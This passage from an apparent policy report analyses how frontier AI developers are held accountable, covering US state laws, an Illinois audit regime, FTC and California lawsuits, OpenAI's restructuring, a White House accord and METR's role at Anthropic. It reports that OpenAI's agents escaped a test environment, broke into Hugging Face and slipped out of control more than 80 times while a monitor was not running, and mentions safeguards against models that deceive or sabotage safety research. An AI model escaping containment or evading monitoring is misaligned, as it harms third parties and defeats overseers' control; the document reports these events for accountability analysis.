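New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies only the company, its owners and its contacts. Neither law lets officials reject a statement because they consider the model unsafe. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

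New York kept a potentially important power for its new office, which can make rules, including new requirements to report or publish safety information. If critics repeatedly find the same figure missing from developers' reports, they can ask the office to require it. This would take time, but they would have to persuade only one office instead of a legislature.

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the act's annual audit as the first of its kind in the United States.

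A large frontier developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

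The auditor can see unredacted versions of the published documents and anything else reasonably necessary for the work. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises, and may forbid copying or note-taking. Unlike METR at Anthropic, the auditor has a legal right of access, but only to what it needs to check compliance.

The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have had many decades to develop theirs, but AI auditing practices are still new. AI auditors will have to decide for themselves, for example, how many records to inspect or how serious a lapse must be before they report it.

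Under Illinois law, auditors compare the company's conduct with its legal duties, which include following its own framework, but they don't have to decide whether the framework is any good. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to define their own measures and criteria instead of only validating the company's, and warn that auditing could become a checkbox exercise. That could happen in Illinois, where a company with a weak framework could pass every year, while a company with a demanding one might fail because it promised more.

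The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied. It must describe and explain any material deviations and recommend improvements to the company's compliance procedures. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the staff in charge have enough authority. The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state emergency agency and the attorney general. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may keep its permitted redactions.

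An adverse audit finding has no automatic consequence. The Illinois General Assembly made it an offence for a company to skip the audit, withhold a required document, fail to report an incident, mislead the public or break its own framework, but failing the audit is not an offence. The company doesn't have to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it rejected them.

The finding can still be very useful to the attorney general. If an auditor reports that a company didn't run a test its framework required, the state can seek a penalty for that breach. Without the audit, the attorney general might never have learned of it. But the attorney general decides whether to sue, and the law doesn't let critics sue in the state's place.

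Illinois also requires only an annual audit, while Brundage and colleagues recommend extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents. The Act requires developers to have a framework and to hire an auditor from the same day, and it sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029. Developers could arrange a trial audit before then, as Levi and colleagues suggest.

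Some of the Act's other duties start a year earlier. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the disclosure statement and the whistleblower rules among the duties that begin on 1 January 2027. The Act sets no later date for incident reports or for the reports that accompany new models. So in 2027 a large developer must summarise the assessments it has carried out under its framework, even though Illinois doesn't yet require a framework. Developers that comply with California's law will already have one.

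### Opposition from Washington

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI developers. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a larger bill. That December, the White House issued an executive order against such laws. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the order relied on lawsuits by the Justice Department and cuts to federal broadband funding.

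An executive order can't repeal a state law. Congress could override such a law, and a court could strike it down if it conflicted with federal law or the Constitution. California's law expressly does not apply where federal law overrides it. As of early December 2026, California's law remains in force, and the other two are still due to take effect in January.

Levi and colleagues note that Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws. At the signing, Governor JB Pritzker said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, the Springfield Business Journal reported. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere.

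All three laws also let state officials allow companies to follow federal incident-reporting rules instead, if the federal government adopts rules that are at least as strict. Illinois further requires any replacement for its law to include equivalent independent audits. Congress could still abolish the audit by overriding the Illinois law, and critics would then lose the only American law that requires frontier developers to admit an independent auditor.

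### The biologist's objection under each law

Suppose the hypothetical company released its model in 2028, when all these duties apply, and is large enough for all four laws to cover it. The biologist suspects the company's test was too easy. The group without the model scored 17 out of 20, and she needs that missing score to prove her suspicion.

In California, the company has to publish a summary of its results, but it could probably leave that figure out. It must also give the public a way to contact it, but it doesn't have to reply. The biologist can write to the attorney general and argue that the company misled the public by saying its test had found no substantial danger. The company would answer that its staff had made an honest mistake. The law excludes risks from information that people can easily find elsewhere, so the company might also use the 17 successes to argue that the information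 was already available online. That argument would be weak, because a routine procedure with a harmless bacterium reveals little about how easily people can find out how to make a weapon.

Even if the attorney general won, the law provides only for a penalty. The company might revise its reasoning by dropping the claim from its next report to avoid another lawsuit, but it could keep selling the model.

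New York's law would give the biologist much the same result. She could also ask the new office to require developers to publish their comparison groups' scores. If it agreed, she could check the company's next test properly, but the rule wouldn't affect the decision she objected to.

In Illinois, she could send her objection to the company's auditor if the company or an earlier report has identified the firm. The auditor could obtain the missing figure, but should still pass the company if its framework let staff design the test as they liked. If the framework instead promised a test "able to detect substantial extra help", the figure would show that the task was too easy to detect such help, and the auditor could report that the company had broken its promise. The attorney general could then seek a penalty.

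In the EU, she would probably do better to go to the AI Office than to the scientific panel, and tell it that the company has failed in its duty to test the model with state-of-the-art methods. The panel needs reason to suspect a concrete risk, and she has shown only that the test couldn't reveal one. The AI Office could demand the missing score without waiting for an alert from the panel.

If the Commission was not satisfied, it could appoint experts to run a harder test. They might find that 4 out of 20 people succeed without the model and 13 out of 20 with it, a gap of 45 percentage points. The Commission would then have good evidence for a serious concern, and could require stronger safeguards or have the model withdrawn. If the experts again found a gap of only 5 points, the company would have much better evidence for its decision. The Act doesn't automatically suspend sales during an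 investigation, so the public could go on using the model for months before anyone knew the result.

| Law | Whom the biologist can tell | What that body can demand | Can it reverse the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI Office, or members of the scientific panel | The AI Office can demand documents, answers and access to the model | **Yes**, the Commission can have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
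| California's SB 53 | The attorney general | A penalty, through a lawsuit | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | The attorney general, or the new office | A penalty, through a lawsuit; the office can require more disclosure in future | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The attorney general, or the company's auditor | The auditor can demand whatever the audit reasonably requires; the attorney general can seek a penalty | No |

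## Regulators and courts that enforce what developers have said

Laws on misleading advertising, share sales and charities are much older than laws written for frontier AI, but they also cover what AI companies say about safety. If a developer falsely tells the public that it closely monitors its experiments, a court may treat the claim as deception, even if the developer meant it only as reassurance.

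### Four ways a statement becomes enforceable

| What the statement is | Who can sue | What they must prove | How a critic's evidence can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A representation to consumers | The Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and some private parties | It was likely to mislead reasonable people about something that mattered to them | It can show that the company had no good basis for the claim |
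| A disclosure to investors | People who bought the shares, and the federal securities regulator | It misstated or left out an important fact | It can show what the company knew, and when |
| A statutory filing, such as a framework under California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | The company broke its framework, or misled the public without a reasonable, good-faith basis | It can compare the promise with the conduct |
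| A condition agreed with an attorney general | That attorney general | The company broke the condition | It can alert the attorney general to a breach |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main US consumer protection agency. It can prove deception without showing that a company meant to mislead anyone or that a particular customer believed the claim. It also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims when they make them. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that the FTC has warned AI companies about unsubstantiated claims.

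This rule would help the hypothetical biologist. If the company had told customers that testing found no substantial danger, she could point out that the test was too easy to reveal any, so the company had no reasonable basis for the claim. She wouldn't have to show that the model was dangerous. The FTC might have more trouble proving that the claim mattered to customers, since few people choose a chatbot based on its biology test results. For a first deception, the agency can usually get an order but not a fine. Breaking that order can cost a company more than $50,000 per violation.

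Investors have stronger rights during a public share sale. If the registration statement misstates an important fact, or leaves out one that investors need to avoid being misled, buyers can sue the company even if the mistake was innocent. A fact counts as important if a reasonable investor would probably have taken it into account. Investors who rely on a statement outside the offering documents, such as a risk report, usually have a harder case because they must also prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that the statement caused their loss.

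A company can be liable for a statement like "We consider the risk low" even though it is an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. If Anthropic's prospectus had repeated the August claim that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, a buyer could have argued that the claim was misleading because it left out the company's private doubts, and could have cited METR's review as evidence.

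Anthropic's prospectus first warned only that the company might be slow to notice an acceleration. Anthropic then revised it to admit that this had already happened. A careful lawyer would have wanted that change, because courts have sometimes found it misleading to describe a risk as only possible when it has already occurred. No court has found any version of the prospectus misleading.

Publishing such evidence before a share sale can also make it harder for investors to win damages, because buyers who already knew the truth can't recover their losses. Public criticism may therefore do more to get a prospectus corrected than to help investors sue over it afterwards.

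### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' promises, made an early allegation under SB 53 that a developer had broken its own framework. The allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, called it the company's first model to reach the High risk level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, but was adding precautions such as automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities.

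The Midas Project argued that these precautions were wrong, or at least didn't include everything required. For models with High cyber capability, OpenAI's framework also calls for misalignment safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. According to Fortune, the group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

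OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report it published with the model. The defence therefore depends on whether the framework can fairly be read that way and whether the model lacked that autonomy.

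The Midas Project could make its case entirely from published documents because OpenAI itself had announced the model's rating. But the dispute shows how much a developer gains by interpreting its own rules. If OpenAI thought the framework was unclear, it could have amended the wording before the release and justified the change. Instead, it explained its reading only in the safety report, which left critics to argue about what the old wording had meant.

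California's authorities would not confirm or deny an investigation. Ten months later, no enforcement action over the model is publicly known, so the allegation remains untested. The authorities' silence doesn't mean they accepted OpenAI's answer.

The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the case as part of a pattern in which companies set aside commitments that conflict with a release. A court would need evidence about this particular release, including the company's internal assessment of the model's autonomy. An attorney general, unlike The Midas Project, can demand that assessment.

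### The FTC's demands

The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic became public at the end of September 2026, amid scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). On 14 October the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that lets it gather evidence before deciding whether to sue.

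Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) summarises what Axios learned from a person familiar with the investigation. In subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, the FTC demanded documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials. It probably wants the marketing materials to compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. In an earlier investigation of OpenAI, the agency asked for everything the company had told people about its products' risks and limitations, and for any research into how consumers understood them.

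The FTC also planned to send demands to third-party AI organisations and to question senior executives, and it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later in October. If the third parties include evaluators, the agency might obtain evidence that a developer had redacted from the evaluators' public reports. That might make evaluators more useful to regulators but developers more reluctant to give them access.

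The agency has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law. It can close an investigation without making a public accusation, and the public may never see the documents it collected.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. It relies on public nuisance law and on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

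SB 53 would have been a poor fit for much of the case, because its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow and the break-in apparently injured nobody. For the public nuisance claim, Bonta has to show that OpenAI's conduct interferes substantially and unreasonably with rights shared by the community, regardless of what the company said. His deception claim depends on OpenAI's statements. He says the company assured people that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely.

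OpenAI has already acknowledged many of the facts, so much of the dispute is likely to be about what they prove.

| OpenAI has acknowledged | Bonta alleges, and still has to prove |
|---|---|
| Its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI could have foreseen this, because it tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment |
| One of its main monitoring systems did not run on these tests | Its public assurances about monitoring and secure testing were misleading |
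| It lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | It misled the public about its safety practices and refused to give investigators full details |

OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those 80 or more incidents, according to the complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). This gap could help Bonta's case, but it doesn't prove deception. Some incidents may have been trivial, and the court will have to decide whether OpenAI gave people the impression that its list was complete.

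An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, also reports that OpenAI said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. If other labs have the same problem, that may explain why the break-in happened, but it doesn't affect whether OpenAI's assurances were true.

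Outside critics had already begun to assemble the case. Four days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Fortune quoted Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, who thought the model appeared to have met the framework's Critical threshold. He asked what safeguards OpenAI would put in place before continuing. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that includes Encode staff, compiled a timeline from details OpenAI had released. In that timeline, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed cyber tests three days later.

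That timeline could help show that OpenAI had been warned. There is no evidence that Bonta relied on these critics, and the state had its own subpoenas. Outside warnings can serve the same purpose in other suits. When Florida sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, the state's attorney general accused the company of ignoring internal and external safety warnings.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as a violation, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled users separately. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum. As of early December, no court has ruled on the allegations.

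Some critics have gone to court themselves. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four non-profits, including Public Citizen, accuse OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX of developing systems the companies can't reliably control, and ask for court orders rather than money. Unlike the attorney general, private parties suing under this law have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which is difficult when the main complaint is about a future catastrophe.

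Much of the non-profits' evidence comes from the companies' own warnings. For example, the non-profits quote Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be too costly for the whole insurance industry to cover. Such a warning helps protect Anthropic from shareholders who later complain that they weren't told of the risk, but it also helps anyone trying to prove that the company knew its products were dangerous.

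### How criticism of OpenAI's restructuring gained legal force

OpenAI started as a non-profit, so attorneys general had authority over it long before there were laws about frontier AI. They supervise charities on the public's behalf and can go to court if a charity's directors neglect its purpose. OpenAI's stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most tasks, benefits all of humanity.

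In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to hand control of its business to a public benefit corporation. The non-profit would keep a minority stake and run charitable projects in areas such as health and education. On 9 April 2025 a coalition of non-profits, foundations and labour leaders petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to intervene. The petition, which the San Francisco Foundation published, argued that the law requires a charity like OpenAI to use its assets only for its charitable purpose. Later that month Not For Private Gain, whose supporters included former OpenAI employees, published an open letter asking Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, to stop the plan.

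OpenAI announced on 5 May that the non-profit would stay in control after all. It said it had heard from civic leaders and talked to both attorneys general. But ten days later, OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition advanced "serious misconceptions". Not For Private Gain wrote again that month to say the new plan was still inadequate, and the negotiations continued until October.

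The two attorneys general then agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the original plan, so readers can match concessions to criticisms.

| Criticism of the 2024 plan | Condition agreed in October 2025 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Profit could outweigh the mission | On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission | Other decisions, such as lobbying |
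| The non-profit would lose control | It appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release | Other shareholders can remove some directors by a two-thirds vote |
| The attorneys general would lose their oversight | OpenAI must meet them regularly and give 21 days' notice before certain changes to the mission or control | The content of the meetings is not public |
| OpenAI might drop its promise to stop competing with a safer project that was close to AGI | The company must publish the charter that contains this promise | The promise is not in its certificate of incorporation |
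| The non-profit would no longer govern AGI | None | The whole criticism |

The critics probably deserve some of the credit. OpenAI mentioned civic leaders, and the conditions closely address several of the objections. But Jennings began her review in October 2024, before OpenAI published its plan and six months before the petition. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* describes her early concern that the safety mission should come first, so she might have demanded similar terms without the letters. The letters alone would probably have achieved much less, because the critics had no power to block the restructuring.

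California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sends disputes to a San Francisco court, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without his consent. This makes it much harder to weaken than a safety framework. But critics aren't parties to it, so they have to persuade Bonta to enforce it. In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI's *CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI* (2026) asked him to reconsider the agreement because of evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Bonta may have grounds to do so if OpenAI gave him inaccurate information, since he agreed on the condition that the information was accurate.

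At the same trial, Zico Kolter, the chair of the safety committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. Outsiders had been unable to find this out before. Kolter said the company had not pushed back. He didn't explain publicly what had worried the committee, so it is still impossible to tell whether outside criticism played any part.

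Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's compliance in September 2026. It thought the company had kept some promises, but found no public evidence that the non-profit had staff dedicated to overseeing safety. OpenAI also had about a month left to name a second director who would serve only on the non-profit's board, and had not yet done so. The group rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors must consider only the mission on safety issues, citing the Hugging Face break-in.

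That rating is a critic's judgement, and a breach would be hard to prove. A bad safety decision doesn't prove that directors were thinking about profit, since they may have misjudged the risk. Bonta would need minutes, messages or testimony about their reasons. His November suit relies on consumer protection and nuisance law, under which he can win without proving the directors' motives.

### Does liability make developers promise less?

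A company that can be sued for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less, and OpenAI's documents offer some evidence of this. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its duties under SB 53 and the European Code of Practice, while keeping its older Preparedness Framework. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI can face penalties under SB 53 for violating the new framework, which is weaker than the older one.

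OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework requires it to stop further development in some areas once a model reaches the Critical level, until adequate safeguards are in place. The group found no such commitment in the new framework. The old framework commits OpenAI to work with third parties on evaluations, but the new one says that the company "may solicit and obtain input". The old framework also covers models that only OpenAI uses, while the new one mostly covers models it releases. These differences are roughly what one would expect if OpenAI wanted to prevent the attorney general from enforcing its more ambitious promises.

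There are other possible explanations. A company may want a shorter document that follows the law's list of requirements. OpenAI also hadn't abandoned the stricter framework, since it paused some training in August after finding that Astra might be Critical. Vague promises were common before SB 53 took effect, as Stelling and her colleagues found in 2025. Anthropic gave competition, not liability, as its reason for dropping its promise to pause.

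Legal deadlines may also have prompted some companies, such as Meta, to publish more detailed frameworks. Liability will most likely lead reluctant companies to write down minimum commitments and discourage ambitious ones from promising much more. That would be a loss, but perhaps a small one if developers often broke or withdrew the ambitious promises anyway.

Vague wording doesn't always protect a company. In consumer law, if reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the company can be liable for the false one. General self-praise, such as "we take safety seriously", is safer for the company because nobody can test it. The best remedy is for lawmakers to specify what a safety framework must contain, so that a company can't escape liability by leaving something out. Attorneys general can do the same in an agreement, as they did with OpenAI.

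OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 but now says it wants a stronger version. An expert told Fortune that this could also hinder its competitors and improve its reputation after the break-in. Even so, a rule that binds every developer would remove one reason for developers to promise less, because a cautious company would no longer be the only one that could be sued for failing to meet the standard.

### Enforcement after the risk

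Courts usually act after something has gone wrong. Bonta filed his suit four months after the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI had released Astra by then. A final judgment could take years. If a model helped someone cause a pandemic, a penalty for misleading statements would do almost nothing to help the victims.

The risk of liability can still change a decision before anyone sues. Anthropic rewrote its warnings about accelerating research before investors bought its shares, when the correction was most useful to them. OpenAI announced new safeguards in August, about three months before California sued. A group of attorneys general had already written to the company about the break-in, but the incident itself had given OpenAI plenty of reason to act, so the threat of legal action may have made little difference.

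A court order can also prevent future incidents. If Bonta wins, a judge could require OpenAI to test dangerous models only in properly isolated environments, and the company would risk contempt of court if it ignored the order. Bonta could ask for a temporary order while the case continues, but he would have to convince the judge that waiting would cause serious harm.

The restructuring agreement is better suited to preventing harm because it applies before a release. The safety committee can block a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. A critic who finds a flaw in time could report it to the committee, and also to Bonta in case the committee ignores it. Neither has to reply, but Bonta could raise the objection at his next quarterly meeting with the company's executives.

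## What accountability remains when no outside body can overrule a developer

A critic can take an objection to OpenAI's safety committee or to California's attorney general, but neither has to act on it, and no American law on frontier AI lets an official reverse a developer's decision to release a model. Developers are still partly accountable under the standard scholarly definition of accountability, but that definition requires more than most of them offer.

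### What the definition requires

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a study of the European Union's institutions, complains that people use "accountability" for almost anything they like about a government. Bovens defines it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is a person or body. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

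A forum can hold an actor accountable without the power to overrule it. Bovens lists a veto as one possible consequence, along with fines, calls for a minister's resignation and damaging publicity. Ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but are often good at getting wrongs put right. The forum also doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. An audit office can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. In the same way, METR could help hold Anthropic accountable even if only investors or an attorney general could impose consequences for a bad finding.

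Answerability, however, is essential to accountability. Bovens doesn't count publication alone as accountability, because publishing a document doesn't give anyone in particular the right to question it. A system card is therefore useful to a forum but can't replace one. Consultation before a decision doesn't count either, because accountability requires the actor to justify its conduct afterwards. OpenAI's council on well-being gave its opinion on a planned product, but the company never had to justify its decision to the council.

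Bovens accepts that an organisation can impose the obligation on itself, for example by arranging a voluntary audit. So a reviewer the developer invited can still hold it to account.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences, and some think explanation and debate are enough. Bovens includes consequences because without them the actor is only providing information. That seems right for AI developers, since a company that risks nothing can give any explanation it likes. But Bovens counts even bad publicity as a consequence, which makes the definition fairly easy to meet. A developer could be accountable in this sense and still hardly ever change a decision.

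### Duties to answer in other fields

Several bodies that cannot give orders have a right to a reply.

| Critic | Who must reply | Deadline | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Transportation Safety Board | The Secretary of Transportation | 90 days | Recipients of all kinds have adopted about four in five recommendations |
| Coroners in England and Wales | Any organisation or person sent a report | 56 days | No official adoption rate; one study found published replies to 38 per cent of reports |
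| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, under its own commitment | 60 days | Meta has carried out, or reports progress on, about three quarters of policy recommendations |

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, has made more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967. When it makes one to the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the aviation regulator, the secretary must say in writing whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it, and give a timetable for adopting it or reasons for refusing. The board also asks airlines and manufacturers to reply to its recommendations, but they have no duty to do so.

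A coroner who thinks a death has revealed a continuing danger must send a report to whoever could reduce it. The recipient has to describe what it will do or explain why it will do nothing. But there is no penalty for ignoring the coroner, and the coroner has no power to check whether the recipient kept its promises. Researchers at King's College London studied 29 of these reports, about women who died during or after pregnancy between 2013 and 2023, and found published replies to only 38 per cent. Some organisations may have sent replies that nobody published. The Chief Coroner has since begun to name those that don't respond.

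Of the three, Meta is in the position closest to an AI developer's, because it agreed to answer its Oversight Board's policy recommendations without being legally required to.

The adoption rates are high, but they count every recommendation equally. If a board makes ten recommendations, eight to clarify wording and two to delay a product, a company can adopt 80 per cent of them without delaying the product. In 2022 the Oversight Board made 32 recommendations about cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review before Meta could remove them. Meta agreed to carry out 11 in full and 15 in part. It refused to label the accounts of the politicians and business partners whom the programme protected. The labels would have let the public see who was getting special treatment.

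Difficult recommendations can also take so long to carry out that the adoption rate is of little use in judging them. The National Transportation Safety Board began calling for automatic systems to stop trains from colliding around 1970. Congress required them on many lines in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020. The board will count that as a success, even though it took about 50 years and required a law.

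The figures also don't show how many of the changes would have happened anyway. The Oversight Board has a separate category for recommendations that Meta says it already follows but has published nothing to prove it. The transport board's overall rate combines recommendations to the department, which must reply, with those to companies, which don't have to, so it can't show how much the duty to reply adds.

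Even so, these cases show that critics can get many changes adopted without the power to order them. The coroners' experience suggests that the duty to reply is much weaker if nobody enforces it. The transport board also has advantages that AI evaluators lack. It can subpoena evidence, and a regulator can turn its recommendations into binding rules.

### Four premises

People who defend voluntary review of AI developers can argue that it provides real accountability even without a veto. The argument has four premises:

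1. The developer must explain its safety decisions to someone.
2. That person or body is competent and sees enough to judge them.
3. An adverse judgement costs the developer something.
4. The developer cannot cheaply end the arrangement.

The first three come more or less directly from Bovens. The fourth is an addition, but it follows from the idea of an obligation, because a developer that can dismiss its reviewer as soon as a question becomes awkward is not obliged to explain itself.

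### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes its four layers. Each company must monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, give an internal team the power to make sure this monitoring works, and bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to check that it does. An independent board committee must receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

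Under the accord, the developer answers to a board committee that is supposed to get problems fixed, not just reply to them. But the committee is part of the company, and none of the four layers gives the public a right to read the auditor's report. A company could therefore comply with the accord without explaining any of its safety decisions to anyone outside.

The second premise depends on the auditor. Under the accord, the auditor checks whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", so the company is judged against its own intentions. The hypothetical company whose biology test was too easy would pass. The accord also doesn't specify how much the auditor may see. Trump doubted that outsiders could easily do this work. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he said, as quoted by Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding'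 safety commitments*.

The companies have since agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each should have an internal team, an external auditor and a plan for its technical controls by 31 December. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, so an auditor could start work a month before those standards exist. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitment to a first board review is weaker still. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that each company "will aim" to hold one by the end of January.

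A developer might face few consequences for an adverse judgement. Duball reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing the commitments, which Trump called "morally binding". Trump also said that the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). But the companies agreed only to meet regularly and update their standards, which doesn't let OpenAI and Anthropic inspect each other. A broken promise might still count as misleading the public under consumer law, and the developer's board could replace an executive who ignored the auditor.

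The companies that signed the accord could end up answering to a stronger body. Trump suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). By mid-October a government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, had started work and told developers to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". If the task force asked each company to explain its auditor's findings, developers would have to answer to someone outside, but it has not said it will do this.

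The fourth premise is also doubtful. Nothing in the published commitments stops a company from leaving, though withdrawing from an agreement with the president would be embarrassing and might lead to regulation. The accord says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". The threat of federal regulation is fairly weak, because Trump opposes such legislation and Congress has been unable to agree on any.

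On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in. Duball adds that, according to company emails the newspaper had seen, executives pressed for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. An internal team with a duty to raise problems might have made it harder for executives to override those concerns. But the main failure was that the executives didn't listen, since staff had noticed the danger even without an accord.

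### The comparison with bank examiners

When Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, he cited the precedent of regulators placing supervisors inside banks. Anthropic later wrote that it wanted to be "publicly accountable" for its decisions, so METR would be judging the company's confidential evidence partly on the public's behalf.

Bank examiners have much more power than METR. The US government keeps examiners permanently at the largest banks, and the law lets them inspect any of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. The bank must pay for this supervision and can't switch to a friendlier supervisor during an examination. If it doesn't fix a problem, the regulator can issue orders, impose fines and remove executives.

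Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, attacks the comparison on the grounds that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't take away, and that its staff know the company could ask them to leave. Gyges also argues that METR is too small, with about 35 employees, and too close to Anthropic. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared building that also hosts some of them. Gyges also accuses Amodei of a deliberate lie, but the essay's only evidence is the weakness of the comparison.

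Gyges published the essay before METR's embedded team started work, so the team's record is a partial test of it. In November METR criticised what Anthropic had told the public about the speed of its research, and there has been no public sign since then that Anthropic has reduced METR's access. But Gyges is right about the lack of authority. METR had taken a similar view of its own role in an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, where it denied having meant to claim that it provided "meaningful oversight or accountability".

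METR's arrangement is better than a bank examiner's in one respect, because METR publishes its conclusions. Even with the redactions, the public learns far more than a bank's customers do. Examiners' reports and ratings are confidential, and a bank may not publish them, so depositors can't find out that their bank has failed to fix a problem.

| Premise | White House accord | METR at Anthropic | Bank examiners |
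|---|---|---|---|
| The company must explain itself | To its own board committee | To METR, by agreement | To the regulator, by law |
| The forum sees enough to judge | Unknown; the accord doesn't specify the auditor's access | METR often does, the public often doesn't | The regulator does, the public doesn't |
| An adverse judgement costs something | The committee should order repairs | Bad publicity and possibly legal trouble | Orders, fines and dismissals |
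| The company cannot cheaply leave | It can, with some embarrassment | It can, with some embarrassment | **It cannot leave** |

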